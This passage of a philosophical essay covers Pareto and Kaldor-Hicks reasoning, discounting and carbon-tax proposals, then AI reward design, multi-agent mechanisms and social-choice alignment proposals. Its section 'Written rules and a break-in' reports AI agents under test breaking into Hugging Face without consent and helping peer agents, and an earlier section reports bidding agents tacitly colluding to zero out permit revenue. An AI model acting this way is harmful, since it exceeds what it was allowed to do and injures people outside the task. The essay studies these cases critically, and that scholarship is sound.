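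Who counts as alive in both outcomes can depend on how people are identified. Pérez-Nievas and his co-authors imagine a couple who would like two children, Alex and Robin, and would treat them equally. Suppose they have only Alex, who is born in November 2018 and inherits everything. If "Alex" means their first child, whenever born, having Robin as well would make Alex worse off, and the one-child outcome may be A-efficient. But a child born a month earlier or later would be a different person. If birth dates identify people, the couple could have two children at other times, and the Alex of November 2018 would never exist. The parents would be happier, and nobody alive in both outcomes would be worse off.

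Pérez-Nievas and colleagues suggest making the utility of the unborn depend on how well their living siblings do. A planner could then hold, for example, that adding a child is not an improvement if the child would be worse off than its living siblings. This rules out Kay's servitude, but only because the planner has made a moral judgment about which lives are worth adding.

### Discounting harm to later generations

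Cost-benefit analysts usually set the identity problem aside and treat later people as if they would exist anyway. They then discount future harms to their present value, the amount that would grow to the future sum if someone invested it today. At 3 percent a year, money grows about 369-fold in 200 years, so a $1 billion harm 200 years from now has a present value of about $2.7 million.

Suppose a cheap way of burying toxic waste saves people today $10 million but does $1 billion of harm in 200 years. At about 3 percent interest, the winners could cover that harm by setting aside $2.7 million now, so the policy passes a discounted Kaldor-Hicks test by more than $7 million. The result depends heavily on the interest rate. Broome and Foley (2016) note in *A World Climate Bank* that two leading studies of climate policy used very different figures. The Stern Review discounted the future at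 1.25 percent a year, while the economist William Nordhaus put the risk-free market interest rate at about 6 percent.

| Annual rate | Present value of $1 billion in 200 years |
|---|---|
| 1.25% | about $83 million |
| 3% | about $2.7 million |
| 6% | about $8,700 |

At 1.25 percent, burying the waste fails the test. At 6 percent, it would pass even if it saved people today only $10,000.

The argument about investment applies to goods that people can buy and sell. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the future*, points out that someone can consistently discount future commodities without discounting future well-being. A farmer can sow a bushel of wheat and harvest many, but nobody can invest one person's relief from pain and collect 369 people's relief later. Broome thinks the case for discounting even commodities is severely limited.

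Somebody would first have to set aside the $2.7 million for it to reach the victims. Cora's neighbours could still decide to pay her next year, but people who bury waste today will be dead long before it leaks. Without a special fund, inheriting a richer economy would compensate later people for the waste only if the present generation invested the $2.7 million on top of what it would have left them anyway.

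The fund would then have to survive for 200 years. If a war, a fraud or a government short of money had a 0.5 percent chance of destroying it each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting. It would also have to earn the full 3 percent after inflation, taxes and fees. At 2 percent it would reach only about $142 million, a seventh of the harm.

The money would also have to buy what the victims had lost. A billion dollars may replace buildings, but not a poisoned aquifer if there is no other water to buy. Eve's surplus in the Boadway example was false for the same reason.

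Finally, the trustees would have to decide who the victims were and what they had lost. If burying the waste changed who was born, the people who drink the poisoned water would not have existed without the burial. So the trustees could not measure these people's loss against the lives they would otherwise have had. They would need a different baseline, such as a right to clean water.

### Broome and Foley's climate proposal

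Broome and the economist Duncan Foley argue that the present generation can limit climate change without the sacrifice that many people assume is necessary. People who burn fossil fuels ignore the harm their emissions do to others, so they emit more than is efficient. Some change in policy could therefore benefit both them and those they harm.

People in 2200 can't pay anybody in 2026. Broome and Foley compare the two groups to two islands. Smog drifts from Windward Island to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. But suppose the Windward Islanders also float gifts down to Leeward Island. If they cut the smog a little and keep some of the gifts, both islands can be better off.

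The present generation is in a similar position, because it leaves later people roads, cities and unused resources as well as greenhouse gases. It can invest less in roads and more in wind farms and insulation. In the last column of the invented figures below, the present generation also invests a little less overall and consumes the difference.

| | Business as usual | Green investment | Green investment and more consumption now |
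|---|---|---|---|
| Present consumption | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| Value of capital left to later people | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Climate damage left to later people | −30 | −10 | −10 |
| Net inheritance of later people | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Later people bear the cost by inheriting less capital, but they gain more from cleaner air than they lose. Broome and Foley expect them to be better off on average than people today, unless climate change becomes extreme.

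If a generation cared nothing for its successors, it would leave them no gifts, so it could not compensate itself by withholding them. Payment could then pass through people whose lives overlap. The young could pay the old higher pensions in return for emissions cuts, and later receive higher pensions themselves from people born after them. The young would lose if those people refused to pay.

In practice, governments would borrow to pay for green investment and to compensate people who lose from a carbon price. Their bonds would draw money away from conventional investment by raising interest rates. Some of the bonds might need to run for 300 years, whereas bond markets usually treat about fifty years as long-term. Broome and Foley therefore propose a World Climate Bank, with income from carbon taxes and a share of national tax revenues. (The debt is not literally a loan from the future,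 since later governments would repay people living at the same time as themselves.)

They accept Stern's and Nordhaus's conclusion that the best outcome would require the present generation to consume less. But decades of negotiations have convinced them that governments won't accept a sacrifice, so they prefer an improvement that nobody has a reason to block.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in a response also titled *A World Climate Bank*, objects that different climate policies lead to different populations, so the ordinary notion of inefficiency does not apply. In a later version of the proposal, Broome and Foley offered a new definition, under which a situation is inefficient if a change could benefit some existing people, hurt no existing people and leave future people resources at least as good as before.

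Arrhenius asks what "at least as good" means. If it refers to total resources, a future population ten times as large could inherit the same total and have a tenth as much per person, which might leave them in misery. If it refers to resources per person, or to enough for a good life, choosing that measure requires a moral argument. This objection seems right, and Broome grants that changing the definition of efficiency makes its lessons less significant in practice. The switch to green investment may still be an excellent policy, but the reason would then be that it is better if later people live well, whoever they are.

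### A carbon tax that benefits every generation

Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021), in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, used a simulation to look for such a policy. In their model, 55 generations are alive at once. The economy uses coal, oil, gas and clean energy, and fossil fuels become more expensive to extract as they run out. Technology and population change over time, and equations from Nordhaus link emissions to temperature and economic damage. The model computes the carbon tax and transfers that give every current and future generation the same percentage gain in welfare and make that gain as large as possible.

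With climate damage six times as large as in Nordhaus's equations, the best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5 percent a year, reaching about $147 after fifty years. Every generation gains almost 5 percent, but the transfers are large. Some later generations pay up to 50.1 percent of their lifetime consumption, and some current ones receive up to 10.3 percent of theirs. Waiting twenty years to begin cuts the gains roughly in half.

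The tax is a strict improvement only because of the transfers. In an earlier version of the paper, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues used Nordhaus's original damage figures and found that, without transfers, current generations lost up to 0.84 percent and future ones gained up to 7.54 percent. That change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but whether it becomes a Pareto improvement depends on whether governments that do not yet exist carry out the transfers. Workers who relied on Trade Adjustment Assistance lost it within fifty years, and a generation asked to give up half its consumption for an agreement it never made would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

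A later study, *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, divides the world into regions and reduces this burden. Everyone can gain at least 4 percent even if no generation in any region pays more than 10 percent of its consumption. This requires all the major emitters, especially China, to adopt the tax immediately.

The model compares the generation born in 2100 with the tax to the generation born in 2100 without it. Those would be different people, so the gains go to a position, such as being born in 2100, rather than to particular people. The model also counts gains and losses for whole generations, so a coal miner who loses his job can belong to a generation that gains. The philosopher Rob Lawlor argues more broadly that the case for climate policy without sacrifice rests on assumptions that can be challenged, and that making this case could harm both present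 and future generations. Governments told that no sacrifice is necessary might refuse to make any and then also fail to arrange the transfers.

### Paying polluters to stop

The plan also rewards people for ending a harm they had no right to cause. Broome and Foley raise this objection themselves. Suppose a man unjustly hurts someone every day until she pays him to stop. Both prefer the deal to the harm continuing, so it is a strict improvement, but he has still wronged her and has also gained her money. Broome and Foley say that present emitters have no right to compensation, but they would pay them because emitters can block a climate agreement. They would give most of the gains to poor people and to those who have emitted little.

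The largest single payments might go to the owners of coal, oil and gas reserves. Broome and Foley would pay them only what the reserves are really worth. If a company's reserves have a market value of $100 million, but the world could burn only $30 million worth without wrecking the economy that buys the fuel, the company would receive $30 million. In a later paper, Broome also argues for fully compensating workers in these industries. The case for compensating workers is easier to accept, since few of them chose how the world would produce its energy.

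Arrhenius agrees that governments may have to pay off some fossil fuel companies, though he finds it repugnant. But he denies that governments must win over everybody. Reforms such as universal suffrage succeeded without unanimous support because enough powerful people backed them. Governments can also threaten to nationalise a company or pass laws against its interests, which would lower the price it could demand. The company may then end up worse off than under business as usual, in which case the policy is no longer a Pareto improvement.

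The plan counts as an improvement for everyone only if the baseline is continued pollution. If later people had a right to an undamaged climate, as the users of Chapman's stream might have a right to clean water, the present generation would owe them compensation for every ton it continued to emit. If a government decides to compensate companies for their reserves, it should cover only those they owned before it announced the scheme, as with the houses beside the new road.

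## AI systems whose actions affect people who have not agreed

People affected by an AI system may not know that it is running, so they may be unable to bargain as a coal company can with a government that wants to close its mines. Suppose Ana tells a household robot to fetch her a coffee, and it tramples Cora's garden on the way. Ana didn't mention the garden, and nobody asked Cora for permission.

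Designers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward under a formula the designers wrote. If the formula leaves out the garden, the agent loses no reward by trampling it.

### Adding other people to an agent's reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed putting other people's prospects into the formula. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its task and other people then act in the world it leaves behind. At every step the agent earns α₁r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary reward. At the last step it earns

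α₁r₁ + γα₂F

Here F measures how well other people can expect to do from then on, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The designers choose the coefficients α₁ and α₂. The agent ignores everyone else if α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, and it ignores its own task if α₁ is 0.

The agent doesn't have to know who the other people are. Its designers give it a list of possible value functions and a probability for each one. Each value function measures how well somebody could expect to do from any given situation. F has three main versions.

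- Summed gains: the average of all the values, weighted by probability.
- Worst case: the lowest of the values.
- Losses only: the weighted average again, but with no credit for raising a value above its level at the start.

Suppose a robot is deciding about the road, its own reward is the same either way, and Ana, Ben and Cora all start at 0. Adding their values gives the same ranking as averaging them.

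| | No road | Road alone | Road with payment of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gains | 0 | +70 | +70 |
| Worst case | 0 | −60 | +15 |
| Losses only | 0 | −60 | 0 |

Summing gains gives the road the same score whether or not anyone pays Cora. The worst-case version ranks the road with the payment highest. The losses-only version rejects the road without the payment, but it scores a strict improvement no higher than doing nothing, so the robot has no reason to arrange one unless its own task requires it.

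The losses-only version resembles the Pareto criterion, but it doesn't give anyone a veto. If α₁ is 1, α₂ is 10 and there is no discounting, an agent that makes somebody worse off by 1 still scores higher overall whenever its own reward rises by more than 10.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their formulas in small grid worlds. In one test, two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. Every step subtracted a point, so all the scores are negative. The second agent followed a fixed routine, while the first learned what to do under different values of α₂, with α₁ set at 1.

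| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. By going second, the first agent loses 8 points and spares the other a loss of 8, so it goes second only if it gives the other agent's points more weight than its own.

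A high coefficient for one person can hurt another. In a second example, a gardener loses 20 whenever somebody crosses her garden on the way to the exit. The agent walks around the garden if its coefficient for her is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

The coefficients also have to make rewards comparable between people, because different people's rewards may be on different scales. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open where a realistic list of value functions would come from. They also found that an agent may have a reason never to finish, because if other people can expect to do badly once it stops, it can put off the penalty by carrying on. They proved that this cannot happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward and future rewards are not discounted.

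Members of the same group in Toronto later extended this work to beliefs, because an agent that moves a tool leaves other people looking for it in the wrong place. In *Remembering to Be Fair* (2024), they considered fairness over a series of decisions, which an agent can achieve only if it keeps track of whom it has already favoured. An agent with such a record could make losses even out over many policies, where otherwise we could only hope that they would.

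### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent pursue its own reward but make it pay for what it costs the others. (This is the computer scientist Kee Siong Ng, not Yew-Kwang Ng.) At every step:

1. Each agent reports what every possible combination of actions is worth to it, including the later consequences.
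2. A central program chooses the combination with the highest total.
3. The program charges each agent a Clarke tax for what its report costs the others.

In one example, two agents stand at the mouth of a tunnel that leads to a treasure and has room for only one of them. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent goes in, pays 90 and gains 10.

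This works only if the agents reason in the same way. Suppose the first agent expects to pay 90 and therefore reports that going in is worth only 10, while the second still reports 90. The program sends in the second agent, which pays 10 and gains 80, although the treasure is worth less to it than to the first. Ng and colleagues avoid this by specifying exactly how each agent must count future charges. They assume that the agents know how their environment works, but also survey ways for agents to learn approximate values from experience.

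The charge discourages harm without compensating anyone, since in the main version no agent receives money. Ng and colleagues prove that no agent is worse off for taking part, but they assume that nobody places a negative value on any outcome. Cora values the road at −60, which violates that assumption. If we relabel her values as 60 for quiet and 0 for the road, the proof guarantees her only 0, which is what she gets if the council builds the road and pays her nothing. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about the people whom an action harms.

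This framework can treat a shared resource as an agent that never acts. It could represent bystanders who have no agent in the same way, but someone else would have to write down their values.

Ng and colleagues apply the scheme to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a powerful AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They argue that as the paperclips pile up, stopping becomes worth more to everyone else than continuing is worth to the AI, and the program then chooses to stop. They accept that this fails if one agent's welfare outweighs all the others', and that nobody can impose the charges on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose. Those limits seem to exclude the paperclip case, because an AI that could take over the world's resources could presumably also refuse to pay.

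The scheme is more convincing for ordinary pollution. Ng and colleagues describe two oil refineries that together emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day if emissions are free and about 29,000 if each ton costs $190. They then cap emissions at 15,000 tons and auction the permits. When each refinery simply bids what the next batch of permits is worth to it, the auction raises $11.2 million.

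Learning agents that bid for the two refineries, and were rewarded for the refineries' joint profit, drove the permit price down to zero. They did not communicate and observed only how many permits each of them held. The cap still limited pollution, but a government that had planned to use the $11.2 million in permit revenue to compensate people living downwind would have had no money to pay them. The agents' strategy left the refineries better off and everyone outside the auction worse off.

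### Written rules and a break-in

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models also rely on written rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that a model should care about the wellbeing of people it isn't working for. A model negotiating for a client, for example, should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. When a request could cause harm, the model should consider, among other things, whether the harm would fall only on people who have consented to it. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models that act for a user to limit side effects the user did not intend.

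These rules treat consent as one of several considerations, and both companies allow actions that leave some people worse off. That is sensible, since even helping one applicant write a better letter makes the other applicants slightly worse off, but it means the model has to weigh the considerations itself.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

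In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) quote METR's finding that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some gave up points on their own tasks to test techniques that other agents could use. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may not have acted out of concern for each other's welfare, since they may have treated the whole group as a single self.

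Whatever the cause, the case shows a weakness in the idea of making agents considerate. Agents that leave themselves worse off to help others behave as if α₂ were well above zero, but the result depends on whom F includes. Here the agents helped other agents and harmed a company outside the test. In their own experiments, Cassel and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate toward models of their own family than toward other models. They measured how models treat one another, so their results don't show how those models treat people.

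### One AI for people with different beliefs

Each agent so far has worked for one side, but two people, companies or countries could also share an AI. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which policies for a shared AI would be Pareto optimal when each party judges its prospects by its own beliefs.

In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 percent chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse.

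| | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the second policy. Critch shows that a robot cannot follow it by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights, the robot would always cut the cake in half, since two halves give a total utility of 40 and a whole cake for one person gives 30.

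Every Pareto optimal policy maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. To follow such a policy after observing something, the robot must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation. If the cake looks red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1.

- All to Alice: 0.9 × 30 = 27
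- Half each: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20
- All to Bob: 0.1 × 30 = 3

So Alice gets the cake. If she and Bob had had the same beliefs, their weights would have changed by the same factor, and the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem would have been enough.

The shift can become extreme over time. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot makes twenty observations, each of which Alice had thought 60 percent likely and Bob 40 percent. Her weight is then 1.5²⁰ times his, or about 3,300 to 1. Bob has lost almost all influence over the robot because he was a somewhat worse forecaster, even though his interests matter as much to him as they did at the start.

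Critch describes the policy as a way of settling bets, which suggests an objection to it. Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third. No shared belief would make both of them want it, so the policy fails the no-betting condition of Gilboa and his colleagues, and the agreement is a case of spurious unanimity. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, so neither is deceiving the other. That is a reason to let two well-informed governments make such a deal for themselves, but a weaker reason to let them make it for their citizens, who would live with a machine that had stopped serving them because of their government's forecasts.

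Serving Alice alone and ignoring Bob is also Pareto optimal, and Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough. Each party must at least do better than it would without a deal, and a party can gain by exaggerating how well it would do on its own. People outside the deal have no weight, whatever the machine observes.

### How abundance widens the room for mutual gain

Bargaining over a shared AI would be easier if there were much more to divide. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that advanced AI could expand resources so much that rivals would have little reason to fight over shares.

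If two countries have 50 units each and the total grows by half, to 150, each needs at least a third of the new total to be no worse off. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, to 100,000, each needs only 0.05 percent, so almost any division makes both better off, including one that gives 90 percent to one country.

Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. The table gives the changes in utility, calculated with natural logarithms.

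| | Each side, if they split equally | Side that takes 90 percent | Side left with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows by half | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| Total grows a thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

Taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.59 in both rows, so on this measure abundance doesn't make greed less attractive in itself. Drexler notes this and answers that people looking ahead from today would care much less about the difference between two enormous fortunes than the logarithm implies.

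The risk of conflict is a stronger argument and needs no such adjustment. Suppose a country that tries to take 90 percent either succeeds or ends up with the 50 units it had before. When the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 41 percent. When the total grows a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92 percent, because a country that failed would lose an equal share of a much larger total. If failure meant war and ruin, the chance would have to be higher still.

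Abundance helps less with goods whose value to a person depends on how much others have. Not everyone can be the richest person in town, although Drexler points out that everyone could have a high standard of living even with large gaps in wealth. He calls the desire for power over other people a remaining problem.

His argument is also about what rivals have reason to accept, and it doesn't ensure that people with nothing to bargain with get anything. He defines the outcomes he hopes for as ones in which "(almost) everyone is better off". Someone who lives by selling her labour could end up with less than she has now if AI makes that labour worthless, even in a world a thousand times richer. Compensating her would cost the winners very little, but the Kaldor-Hicks test is satisfied whether or not they do.

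### Allowing only improvements on a world without AI

One could instead forbid a powerful AI from doing anything that leaves anyone worse off. Thomas Cederborg discusses this proposal in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which examines several rules an AI might use to combine the wishes of billions of people. He assumes that the AI knows exactly what everyone wants, and he looks for what could still go wrong.

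Under majority rule, 51 percent of people could have the other 49 percent tortured, even if the majority only slightly preferred it. In ordinary politics, a slim majority that tried this would risk a civil war, but a majority backed by a powerful AI would not.

Different people's utilities have no common unit, which makes them hard to add up. One solution is to rescale each person's utilities to have a variance of 1 across the available options. But if Bob cares about only one of N options and is indifferent among the rest, rescaling puts his favourite about √N units above the others. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the whole range is only about 3.5 units. With a million options, Bob's preference outweighs those of 288 such people, even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them. With 10²¹ options, it outweighs those of everyone on Earth. An AI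 that could rearrange the world in countless ways would have at least that many options.

Another rule has a delegate for each person negotiate as though one randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this as part of coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The rule protects minorities, because anyone's vote might be drawn. But it also rewards threats, giving people more influence the more harm they want to do. Suppose there are a thousand people, and Bill would use his vote to impose a loss of 50,000 on each of the others. Each of them then has an expected loss of 50, and would give up nearly that much to change his vote. If Bill wanted to impose a loss of only 500, he could extract no more than 0.50 from each.

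Restricting the AI to Pareto improvements removes the threat. Improvements are measured against how each person would fare if nobody built a superintelligent AI, and a random draw may choose only among the permitted improvements. Bill can no longer vote to hurt anyone, because that would leave his victims worse off than if the AI had not been built.

Cederborg objects that in a large population there are no permitted improvements. For example, Fred might consider Hana a heretic and believe that any AI able to punish her has a duty to do so.

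| | Hana, compared with no AI | Fred, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI punishes Hana | Worse off | Better off |
| The AI does not punish Hana | No worse off | Worse off |

Whatever the AI does, one of the people it affects is worse off than if the AI did not exist. This is true even if it does nothing, because one of them, Fred, objects to a world in which such an AI neglects its duty.

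If Fred minded only improvements to Hana's life, the AI could still help everybody else and leave her as she was. But two people who each minded improvements to anyone's life except their own would together block help to anybody. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of being like this, a world of eight billion people would have a 99.7 percent chance of containing at least two of them.

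The argument is valid if every preference counts and nothing can compensate Fred. If something can compensate him, some improvements are permitted again, but each must compensate him for his distress at Hana's good fortune. The restriction stops people from gaining by threatening harm, but it still rewards them for resenting other people's happiness.

Most people would say that Fred's wishes about Hana should not count. They are probably right, but excluding those wishes, as Tuzet did with drinking, requires a moral judgment about which preferences deserve weight. Cederborg would leave much of that judgment to the person concerned. He argues that an AI should not adopt preferences about someone unless she has a meaningful say in whether it does. Hana could then refuse to let Fred's hatred count, and Beth could let Adam's goodwill count.

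This idea is attractive for dealing with hateful preferences, but it is harder to apply to ordinary complaints. If neighbours want a factory owner to stop polluting their stream, their preference is about what he does, and he would gladly refuse to let it count. Someone has to decide whether a preference like theirs is about his life or their own water.

Using a world without AI as the baseline raises problems even without fanatics. If a dictator would have ruled for another twenty years in that world, an AI that helps his subjects vote him out makes him worse off, so the rule protects his power. And if the world without AI would have been terrible, almost anything counts as an improvement. An AI that saved humanity from a plague and then kept everyone in moderately comfortable prisons might satisfy the rule. The AI would also have to forecast the history of the world without AI, in which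 many of the people born later would have been different people.

### A floor under each person's losses

A baseline is easier to use when it is simpler than an alternative history. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model with one that chooses between two answers by tossing a coin. The method maximises total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. If the floor is zero, nobody may be worse off than with the coin.

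Suppose a model faces two questions equally often, each with two possible answers, A and B. The first two columns show how much each person prefers A to B, and the last two show how much each person gains or loses, compared with the coin flip, over one question of each kind.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | No floor | Floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +6 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Ben | +4 | +2 | +3 | +1.67 |
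| Cora | −6 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | +6 | +5 | +3.67 |

Without a floor, the model always answers A, because the total for A is positive on both questions. Compared with a coin flip, which gives A half the time, each person gains or loses half of the amounts in the first two columns. Cora loses 3 on the first question and gains 1 on the second. With a floor of zero, the model still always answers A to the second question, but answers A to the first only two-thirds of the time. This reduces Cora's loss on the first question to 1, so she breaks even overall.

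Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the example, the planner reaches the same result by counting Cora's preferences five-thirds as much as the others'. The total for the first question is then zero, so the model can answer it in any proportion.

One test of the method used the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Companies usually pool such comparisons to train their models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both pooling and maximising total welfare left some of these people worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a floor on each person's welfare kept everyone at or above it but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences.

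With a floor of zero, the planner always has an option, because the model can toss the coin. But if Fred and Hana want opposite answers to every question, and care about each question equally, tossing the coin is the only option. So the method doesn't refute Cederborg. It only shows how much is lost by protecting everyone, and lets the planner choose a lower floor if the loss is too great.

The floor of zero also avoids a problem with measuring preference strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer this strength from how consistently people choose. In their model, someone who picks A over B 99 times in 100 has about twice as strong a preference as someone who picks A 90 times in 100. A person who finds a decision agonising may waver and so appear not to care. That would reduce her weight in the total, but doubling or halving all her numbers doesn't change whether she is above or below zero.

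The floor protects only the people whose preferences the researchers have. Some of their other data consisted of people's opinions about who should receive a donated kidney. A floor on those people's losses limits how far the system may depart from their opinions, but it does not protect the patients waiting for kidneys.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Future AI systems may also negotiate with one another on behalf of their owners, and some negotiations will break down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, proposes a way to make breakdowns less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that owners give their representatives so that no owner is worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played. Because this holds in every case, owners don't have to estimate how likely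 a breakdown was under the original instructions.

Their example is the Demand Game. Two countries each send a representative to a disputed strip of land. Each can come heavily or lightly armed, and can either demand the land or hold back. If one comes heavily armed and the other lightly armed, the first gets 5 and the second gets −5. The table shows the payoffs when both are armed alike.

| | Both heavily armed | Both lightly armed |
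|---|---|---|
| Both demand the land | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that side, 0 for the other | 2 for that side, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Left to themselves, both representatives come heavily armed, because each does better that way whatever the other does. The danger is that both then demand the land.

Simply agreeing to disarm would not be safe in this sense. With light arms, demanding the land is always better than holding back, so both representatives would demand it and each country would get 1. Suppose that without the agreement, the first country's representative would have demanded the land while the other held back. The first country would then have got 2, so disarming would leave it worse off by 1.

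The owners can instead tell their representatives to come lightly armed and to choose as though a clash would still give each side −3. The representatives then face the same decision as before. If they would have made the same choices in the original game, the results differ only when both demand the land, and each country then gets 1 instead of −3.

This method lets the owners avoid a fight without first agreeing on who deserves what. But each owner must be able to check the other's instructions, since a representative who secretly came heavily armed would get a payoff of 5. The representatives must also treat the disguised game like the original one.

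The guarantee covers only the players. People who live on the disputed land would probably also prefer a lightly armed clash, but any benefit to them is accidental. Suppose instead that the players are two shops whose pricing programs sometimes start a price war. A safe Pareto improvement for the shops could replace the price war with a harmless signal, such as a rude advertisement, and keep prices high. Both shops would gain and every customer would lose, much as the refineries gained when their bidding agents stopped competing for permits. Counting the customers as players would fix this in theory, but they have no representative in the game, and the shops have no reason to give them one.

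### Standards that everyone could accept

Most of these proposals start with each person's preferences and look for a way to combine them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, rejects that starting point. It argues that preferences often fail to capture what people value, and that designers should instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant. In its view, all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper calls this approach contractualist because it looks for rules that people with different values could each accept.

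This has a practical advantage for people outside the conversation. An agent that follows the rule "do not enter a company's computers without its permission" does not have to estimate how much Hugging Face would mind. Two companies that disagree about almost everything could accept that rule, just as people with different tastes in houses accept the same fire regulations. The rule would also bind an agent that stood to gain a great deal by breaking it. If the agent instead weighted other people's losses by a coefficient, a large enough gain would outweigh them.

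A defender of preferences can reply that the standards still have to settle trade-offs. A rule about how low delivery drones may fly over Cora's house must balance her quiet against the price of everyone's parcels, and it is hard to see how the stakeholders could choose a height without asking how much each side cares. If they must all actually agree, Cora and Fred can each veto the rule. If it is enough that they would agree under suitable conditions, the agreement is only hypothetical, and its content depends mostly on which conditions are chosen.

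Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people can agree on standards for a particular role much more easily than on a single goal for an all-powerful AI. Fred and Hana might both accept a rule for drones, even though they could never agree on what an AI that runs the world should do with Hana. That seems right, and it is a reason to build many systems with limited roles. It is less useful for a system powerful enough to decide everything at once, because Fred then has no reason to settle for a rule about drones.
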